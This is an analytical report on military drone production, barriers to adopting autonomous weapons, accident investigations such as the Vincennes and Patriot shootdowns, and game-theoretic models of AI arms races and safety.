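Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about three million in 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Ukrajinská ekonomika prošla výraznou „dronizací“*. Russian output has also grown quickly, but by a smaller factor. Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026) reports a claim by Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, that factories have raised FPV production roughly thirtyfold in three years and can now build as many in a day as they built in a month in 2023. Other figures in the table come from UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), VTC News' *Nga tăng tốc sản xuất máy bay không người lái* and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

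| Country | Figure | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 3 million FPV drones made | 2025 | Hospodářské noviny |
| Ukraine | 8–9 million FPV drones planned | 2026 | A Ukrainian soldier and former MP, in UA.News |
| Russia | 1.4 million drones of all types made | 2024 | President Putin, in VTC News |
| Russia | Capacity of over 15,000 FPV drones a day (about 5.5 million a year) | June 2026 | Manturov, in Világgazdaság |
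| Russia | 7.3 million FPV drones planned | 2026 | Ukraine's commander-in-chief, in VTC News |
| United States | Over 1,300 one-way attack drones delivered to Central Command | January to early November 2026 | The Pentagon, in MeriTalk |
| China | No comparable military figure; over 80 percent of the global drone market | 2026 | Steckler |

Planned production and capacity can differ from actual output, and Russia and Ukraine both have reasons to exaggerate. Ukraine's estimate of Russia's planned production is about a third higher than the capacity Russia claims. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) has two errors in its headline. The figure is for deliveries to the army, not production, and those deliveries rose by about 270 percent, to almost 3.7 times the 2025 level.

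The American figure covers one region and a different kind of drone, which ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) describes as a deep-strike weapon. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so it would use 1,300 in under four hours.

China may have the greatest production capacity, because its factories already supply most of the world's civilian drones and many of the parts in drones made elsewhere. Russia gets Chinese motors, batteries, optics, navigation systems and microprocessors through front companies and intermediaries, according to Forsal's *7 milionów dronów. Rosja przygotowuje się do potężnej ofensywy* (2026). China denies supplying military technology. Ukraine itself assembled 96 percent of the drones it used in 2024, but Steckler finds that it still depends on Chinese components,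 even though China has banned sales of some key parts to it.

The United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive", though American wages, about ten times Ukrainian ones, also raise the cost. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Russian and Ukrainian drones, in turn, depend on advanced processors from the American company Nvidia. In a war with China, however, the United States would lose access to Chinese parts that it needs by the million.

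### Eight barriers to adoption

Money and technology explain only part of the American delay. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups in his August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, starting with technical problems. For example, an enemy will try to look unlike anything in an AI system's training data. US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera this way by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

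Steckler's example of cultural inertia is an Army programme that paired Apache helicopters with the ageing Shadow drone. The drone took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme for about a decade. Officers won promotion by reporting success, and the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion partly for its commitment to the idea.

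Bureaucracy can slow even a programme that everyone supports. When the Pentagon bought the Switchblade, a small attack drone, it put one office in charge of the aircraft and another in charge of its munition. Congress can also refuse to let a service give up old equipment. The Air Force has tried for more than ten years to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better able to survive jamming, but appropriations committees have repeatedly stopped it.

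More spending on commercial AI can make military robots harder to build, because AI companies compete for the same manufacturing capacity. A start-up that builds uncrewed ships told Steckler it competes with data-centre developers for production lines at Caterpillar, which makes the same engines for ships and backup generators.

Testing and evaluation also take time. The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, first flew a year after its 2012 contract but was not ready for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier there told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This approach makes sense for a cheap drone with a pilot, but not for an expensive aircraft that chooses its own targets.

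A system that passes its tests still has to fit into a unit, which Steckler calls integration. During fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, the captain of a US warship delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The last barrier is oversight, meaning the time people take to approve an attack. Pilots recalled waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The difference came mostly from the rules and had little to do with software.

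Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to lower most of these barriers, but not all. Political resistance would fall first, bureaucracy would soon follow, and testing would speed up. Commanders would abandon old habits once those habits got people killed, as Ukrainian leaders did after initially dismissing FPV drones. But factories could not immediately produce missing batteries and chips, and no amount of money would solve some technical problems. Integration would also remain slow. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and pilots needed several more months to use them well.

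His examples come from his own service, interviews and history, so they show that each barrier exists but not how much delay it causes. Some of the barriers also protect soldiers. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before finishing its tests, and lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to the enemy.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

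The Pentagon's main attempt to overcome these barriers was Replicator, a programme launched in 2023 to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, according to a Congressional Research Service review cited in Newsmax's *Trump Pushes Massive Drone Surge Despite Replicator Issues* (2025). Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each.

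Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed its funding. It had no separate budget line, so it depended on the services' money, contracts and choice of aircraft. Some of the systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), and several did badly in exercises. Supporters reply that Replicator showed the Pentagon could move small drones from concept to units much faster than usual. They have a point, given how slowly its major programmes move, but Replicator mostly bought a weapon that already existed, which is much easier than developing a new one.

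In 2025 the Pentagon gave the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, with less than two years to deliver a reliable fleet. In July 2026 the Pentagon combined the group with two other organisations under a single manager for uncrewed systems. By October, Special Operations Command was absorbing the group into a new task force, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

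Deliveries have improved, but mostly of defences against drones. In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, since the start of the year. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, about 1,300 were attack drones, and just over 100 were boats and underwater vessels. The defences matter to troops under attack from Iranian drones, but they are not the large attacking force promised under Replicator.

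The next step is Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would have some of the powers of a separate military service. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners must discuss those powers with Congress by 31 December, propose a commander to the president by 7 January and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

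The command needs approval from Congress, although according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law in time. A single headquarters could fix the divided responsibility that delayed the Switchblade, but it would not produce batteries or motors. Repeated reorganisation also causes delays, because every new office needs time to hire staff and learn what the previous office's staff knew. The number of working drones that units have in late 2027 will be a fairer test of the command than whether it opens on schedule.

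### Do smaller wars speed up larger rivalries?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider it "likely" that wars not fought between great powers accelerate military AI competition. Combat shows other countries which weapons work, and allies pass on what they learn. They combine case studies with simple models that break the risk into steps, then rate each step in words from a scale British intelligence uses, where "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent. They apply this estimate only to the direction of the effect, not its size. In their view, whether faster competition makes a war between great powers more probable depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

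A cheap American drone called LUCAS supports their argument. Its maker, a company with perhaps 15 employees, copied the Shahed, an Iranian drone that Russia has used heavily in Ukraine. The company won a contract in the summer of 2025, and within a year American forces were flying LUCAS in the war against Iran. The Pentagon has also ordered 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian manufacturer.

The evidence is less clear than it looks, because the paper's definition of a smaller war includes one between a great power and a weaker state. Russia's huge increase in drone production is mainly a response to Ukraine and would probably have happened without any rivalry with the United States. But Replicator began as a response to China's numerical advantage, so great-power rivalry was already driving American plans.

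A better test is how a great power behaves while other countries fight. By that measure the effect was slow, since Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems three and a half years after Russia's invasion. Most of what has spread so far is cheap hardware and piloting skill, not advanced AI. Drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels, for example, rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and Kempkey and her colleagues conclude that human skill is what the cartels have gained from war zones so far.

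## What accident investigations have found

Combat footage seldom shows why a drone missed its target, but accident investigators can often explain a failure because they have data recordings, wreckage and crew testimony. The shootdowns of an airliner in 1988 and of two allied jets in 2003 left especially detailed records. The American air-defence systems involved predate modern machine learning, but each showed its crew a computer-generated picture of the airspace that they had very little time to question.

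### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing some 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

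| Time before the order to fire | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | A new contact 47 miles away | Treated it as unidentified and presumed hostile |
| 4 minutes | One brief military identification code | Took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 3 minutes | The aircraft 28 miles away and climbing | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
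| 2 minutes | The aircraft climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire because the ship detected no fighter radar |
| Last 20–30 seconds | The aircraft still climbing, to about 13,000 feet | Believed it was diving towards the ship |

Aircraft identify themselves by answering a radio query with a code, and Flight 655 was sending the code assigned by the control tower. The military code may have come from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had aimed his query at the airport, and the system kept checking for replies there unless he moved the setting by hand to follow the airliner. Flight 655 also failed to answer repeated radio warnings.

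The false reports of a dive are harder to explain. A sailor called them out over the ship's internal circuit, eventually yelling, although his own console would have shown the plane climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed them on without checking the console in front of him. The captain was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the large screens he relied on could not show altitude. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story misread information that contradicts it.

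A later account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, points to the software. The captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, but Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. The answer was that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner. The mix-up probably doesn't explain everything, because the sailor reported a dive more than once. But it suggests that a design fault mattered more than it seemed to in 1988.

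The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the contact climbing and judged it to be an airliner. He said nothing because he assumed Aegis gave a better picture than his own radar.

The reviewing officers disagreed about blame. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal and censured the air-warfare adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive and held Iran mainly responsible. The defence secretary had the censure withdrawn. Crowe wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but asked engineers to consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

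### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used its Patriot missile system mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles, but crews could also use it to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. On 22 March, as a British Tornado jet began its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The system queried the aircraft's identity and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

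The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory review, puts the time at under ten seconds. The difference matters because the crew could have called another unit in a minute but not in ten seconds.

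The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. The programmers had based the missile criteria on weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider view of the airspace. They also had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

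Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers broke launch procedures. The published summary does not explain why. According to a 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database, the first battery alerted a coordination centre, which did not catch the error because it also marked the jet's path as a missile track.

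There had been warning signs of these errors. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, recalled in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw missile tracks where there was only an American aircraft or nothing at all. Hawley reports that Patriot tests had found the misclassification problem before the war. Software upgrades did not fully fix it, and the crews' training did not cover it. Crews instead learned routine drills and a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training.

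The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software had mistaken even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control.

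Crews testing new Patriot software in 2006 still faced the conditions that had led to the shootdowns, and sometimes shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Hawley also found no mention of the Vincennes in the programme's human-factors documents, although specialists had discussed that case widely.

### Uncrewed boats off California, 2025

More recent cases are less well documented. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters reported that an uncrewed boat had stalled off California during a US Navy trial the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat had ended up in the water during a separate test.

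Reuters had video of the collision and a dozen sources familiar with the programme, but these cannot replace a technical inquiry. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report, attributes the setbacks to software and communication failures, with some human error. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it too late or was following an operator's instructions.

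### The school in Minab, 2026

The Pentagon has investigated its strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, but has not published its report. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children; some counts exceed 170 deaths. Unnamed officials involved in the investigation described its findings to Bloomberg, whose article the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

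According to those officials, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven. They expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. The site went into Maven with an outdated label as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists also took several minutes instead of hours. None of this establishes that AI misidentified the school or decided to attack it, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction.

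The wrong label was a human failure. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows play markings on the ground. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff working by hand from the targeting database would have started with the same wrong label, though they would have had more time to look at a recent image.

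Palantir, Maven's main contractor, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a function that checks target intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some. If so, the check that staff had wrongly assumed was in place seems to have been technically possible.

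Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, another safeguard, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a finding that did not depend on AI's role.

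### Five kinds of cause

The table sorts the main causes that investigators and journalists have reported.

| Cause | Vincennes | Patriot | Uncrewed boats | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No altitude on the large screen; reused track number | Overly broad missile criteria; largely automatic operation | Software and communication failures | Analyst's notes and targeting data in separate systems |
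| Testing | Little experience of Aegis in battle | Known misclassification not fixed | Failures occurred during trials | No public finding |
| Training | Inexperienced officer in a key air-defence post | Routine drills and too much trust in software | Some human error | Staff misunderstood what Maven checked |
| Time pressure | Less than a minute for the final decision | Under ten seconds to about a minute | No public finding | Target lists prepared in minutes |
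| Bad data | Stray military code | No identification reply | No public finding | Outdated label |

The categories overlap, and the choice between them can decide whether anyone fixes a problem. Hawley found that officials often dismissed problems in Patriot tests as training issues to be dealt with later, and that in most cases nobody dealt with them. Calling a problem a training issue can also put the blame on the operator. Better training might have led the crew to question the missile symbol on its screen, but the symbol might never have appeared if the criteria had been narrower.

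In the fatal cases, weak evidence led to a firm label early on. One stray code led to the label "F-14", a descending jet without a working transponder was labelled "missile", and an old database entry led to the label "military facility". People later in the process mostly saw the label and not the doubts behind it.

### Was haste against a rival a cause?

Haste contributed to the fatal accidents, but it mostly came from fighting or planning a battle rather than from developers cutting corners to beat a competitor. The Vincennes crew hurried because they thought a fighter was about to attack. They also knew the danger of waiting, because an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS Stark, in 1987. After that attack, the Navy told commanders that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

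The Patriot accidents are partly evidence against the idea that rivalry makes developers careless. The misclassification problem lasted for years, and the United States had no close military rival for much of that time. Hawley describes an apparent lack of urgency among developers after the 1991 Gulf War, so complacency after an apparent success seems a better explanation than a race. However, the Army sent one battery into the 2003 Iraq war before its communications equipment arrived, which suggests a hurried deployment.

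The boat programme comes closest to an arms race. The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* describes it as part of a race with China and reports nearly $5 billion in new funding for autonomous vessels. However, no public evidence shows that the Navy or the companies skipped a check because of China. A collision between two empty boats during a trial may even show that the testing was working.

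Minab is the clearest case in which haste to act against an adversary was a cause. The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The United States chose when to attack, so it had more control over this deadline than the Vincennes crew had over theirs. The Pentagon had also rapidly expanded its use of Maven over the previous year, which may help explain why staff misunderstood it, but the investigators have not publicly made that connection.

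### How common are such failures?

Case reports cannot give an accident rate. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 percent. Dividing the same two losses by 41,000 sorties gives about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often an engagement was a mistake, and the second measures the risk to a friendly crew on each sortie. Case reports also leave out near misses, because investigators seldom open an inquiry when an operator rejects a false track.

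Secrecy makes the sample of published investigations worse. The Defense Science Board's full Patriot report is classified. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials intended to withhold the nearly finished Minab report until after the elections, while members of Congress sought to force its release. Failures in classified programmes may never become public. Published findings can also depend on who investigates. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) blames the aircraft's transponder and clears the Patriot crew of negligence, whereas the British inquiry also faulted Patriot's software criteria, rules and training.

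Defenders of automation can reply that people make fatal errors without it. During the same 2003 war, one British tank fired on another, killing two soldiers, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a British vehicle, killing one, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. The Vincennes case also supports their argument, since the crew made the error even though the radar data were correct. An automatic warning that the plane was climbing might have saved it.

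A fair comparison would give equally trained crews the same simulated attacks, some with automatic identification and some without. Testers would count both the friendly aircraft each group shot down and the enemy missiles it let through, because a crew could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing. But to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of mistaken shots is below one in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 independent encounters without one. Software could complete that many alone, but human crews could not, and a test without crews would miss errors like those aboard the Vincennes.

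## Formal models of races and safety

A formal model can compare how careful developers would be with and without a rival, which accident investigators cannot do because they cannot rerun events. The modeller must first assume what each side wants and can do, and then works out how rational players would behave. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. Most of the models below describe a race between states or companies to build one very powerful technology.

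### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

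A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets the weight of capability in a team's score. Cutting every precaution adds only 1 to that score, so it can decide the race when μ is small, but capability usually decides it when μ is large.

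Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

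s = μ / (en), with a maximum of 1.

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has to gamble. The same balance of gain and cost gives

s = x / (en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

The most capable team always wins. If μ is below en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). The term nμ/(n + 1) is the average capability of the best of n teams. Dividing it by en − e + 1 gives the winner's average safety level, which the formula subtracts from 1. For larger μ the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ).

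If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must choose a level below s − Δ, for an expected payoff slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. Averaging over all possible gaps gives a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, the risk is this expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ).

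### A worked example

The table applies these formulas to a race in which μ is 1.5, so capability matters somewhat more than cutting corners.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Two bitter rivals with no information each choose a safety level of 1.5/2, or 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk. When each knows its own capability, the more capable rival has an average capability of 1.0 and sets its safety level at half its capability, so the average risk is 50 percent. When everything is public, the average lead is 0.5, but the average safety level is 0.48 because a lead of more than 1 cannot raise safety beyond the maximum.

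Adding three teams raises the risk in every column. With no information, for example, each of five teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less reason to worry about what happens when it wins. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column and, with no information, removes it entirely.

Adding rivals can make a race safer. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3 percent for two teams but only about 1 percent for five. Merging competitors, which Armstrong and colleagues generally favour, could therefore increase the risk in a race that depends mostly on skill.

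### What this means for secrecy

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams do not know anyone's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This result is not an argument for secrecy, because a government that classifies a programme to hide it from rivals still learns about its own capabilities from its tests.

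The fairer comparison is between the last two columns. Hiding capabilities from rivals lowers the risk from 52 to 50 percent when two teams are bitter enemies, but raises it from 30 to 33 percent when enmity is halved. Secrecy has a much larger effect when skill dominates. At μ = 4, it lowers the risk between two bitter enemies from 23 to 8 percent. This is because the danger under secrecy arises only when both teams are weak, while under openness the teams need only be close in capability, which happens more often.

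Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Their model cannot include this effect because the teams choose only once and never negotiate.

### When the better team can lose

The key assumption of the 2013 model is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop it for a race between two states. They call a state's capability minus its safety level its performance, k, and give state 1 a chance of winning equal to

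exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance brings victory. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of the time if m is 2 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20. The results approach those of the 2013 model as m grows without limit. As m approaches zero, the outcome comes to depend only on luck, so neither state has a reason to cut corners on safety.

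Learning about a rival can calm a race or intensify it. States compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but if the gap is narrow, both cut precautions to get ahead. In one of the paper's examples (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9), public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. Luck removes much of the temptation to cut corners in a close race when information is public, but when it is private, states that think they are weak keep taking risks.

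This reverses some of the advice a reader might take from the 2013 model. A new field, where nobody is sure which approach will work, probably has a low m, so openness would help. A race to finish a design that everyone understands has a high m and may be safer if each side keeps its progress secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American missile build-up after 1957 was a case of harmful secrecy, because the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. They argue that the race might have been avoidable if the Soviet Union had credibly shown its real strength. But Khrushchev was boasting to hide a weakness, and a state in that position has little reason to reveal its real strength.

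Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state gets only half the benefit of its own care and so invests less in it. In the worked example with two bitter rivals and no information, the safety level falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 25 to about 63 percent. This version probably fits military AI better, because a state that comes second in developing a weapon will usually field its own anyway.

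In another extension, states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A careful state takes more risks against a careless rival than it would against another careful one. One state's carelessness can therefore make its rival less careful, even if neither side's capabilities change.

### Laggards who will not wait

In the models described so far, states choose once. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. In each period, two states can each deploy a technology or wait and perhaps learn more about it. Each state's knowledge has three levels, and a state that reaches the third can no longer cause a disaster. Before then, it can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version it understands better.

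A lagging state's behaviour depends on how hostile it is and how well its current technology works. If it is very hostile and has a fair chance of winning with what it has, it deploys early and accepts the danger. Catching up then lowers the overall risk, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A lagging state that is less hostile, or too far behind to win, waits instead. If it then catches up, the race becomes more dangerous because both states start deploying.

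In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a wider public gap always makes the leader safer. The results differ because capability in that model only raises a team's score, while in the model by Stafford and colleagues knowledge also makes a given level of performance safer. Whether helping a lagging team would calm a race therefore depends on whether the team would use the help to reduce its risks or to re-enter a race it had given up.

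Stafford and colleagues also show how a safety improvement can raise the total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys it until the laggard catches up or the leader masters the technology, and the overall risk of disaster is about 4 percent. If safety work lowers the chance per deployment to 16 percent, both states deploy it, and the overall risk rises to about 17 percent.

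The paper applies this to autonomous weapons. A partial improvement in safety could persuade a government to field a weapon it would otherwise have held back, even though substantial risks remained. This is not a general case against safety research, because states with high enmity are already willing to deploy, so improvements are more likely to reduce the total risk. A large enough improvement reduces it at any level of enmity.

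The main results still hold if even the third level of knowledge carries some danger, if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, or if more than two states compete. However, the pace of research is fixed in the model, so states cannot speed it up by spending more. The analysis also concentrates on the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so the results are a best case.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, whereas the players in the earlier models calculate their best move. Ignoring safety spreads in this population when a developer can win quickly, even though no one is reasoning strategically about a rival. In longer races, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so strict rules for everyone could do harm.

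### Deploying first when everyone shares the disaster

The simplest argument that rivalry forces haste is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an AI arms race as such a dilemma. In its account, states value relative capability above absolute safety, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and each cuts safety work to the minimum. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about what states value. If they feared a disaster more than falling behind, the dilemma could disappear.

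In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) discusses a formal model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of an AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan argues that this holds only before a race begins, and that the size of the disaster stops mattering once the race is under way.

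His argument takes a few lines of algebra. A state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the state gets a prize V, less a share S that goes to its rival. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The two payoffs are:

- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to go first when the upper payoff is larger. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the state deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of D.

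Suppose that I is 1, D is 10, the chance of safety is one half and the winner takes everything. Each state will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 12. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both states race towards an outcome that each expects to be worse than nothing. A larger disaster widens this region.

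The result depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy just as dangerous a system. Tan shows that this assumption fails in a nuclear standoff, where a state can preserve the peace by not striking. The harm from a disaster then no longer cancels out, and the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 12. Tan's disagreement with the RAND researchers is therefore about whether restraint by one state can still lead to restraint by the other.

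Tan also considers ways to change the payoffs. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45 percent of the prize would remove the suicide region. Requiring states to post a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate, would also remove it, though he concedes that nobody could post such a sum.

A race can become more dangerous when a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, the threshold in the example falls to zero. The state would deploy first even if there were no prize, because it thinks it is protecting the world from a more careless rival. Both states can believe their own system is the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

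### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can both hold back. Each either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which makes its eventual system completely safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and C is the harm from a catastrophe. Uncertainty about the technology, σ, works as the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

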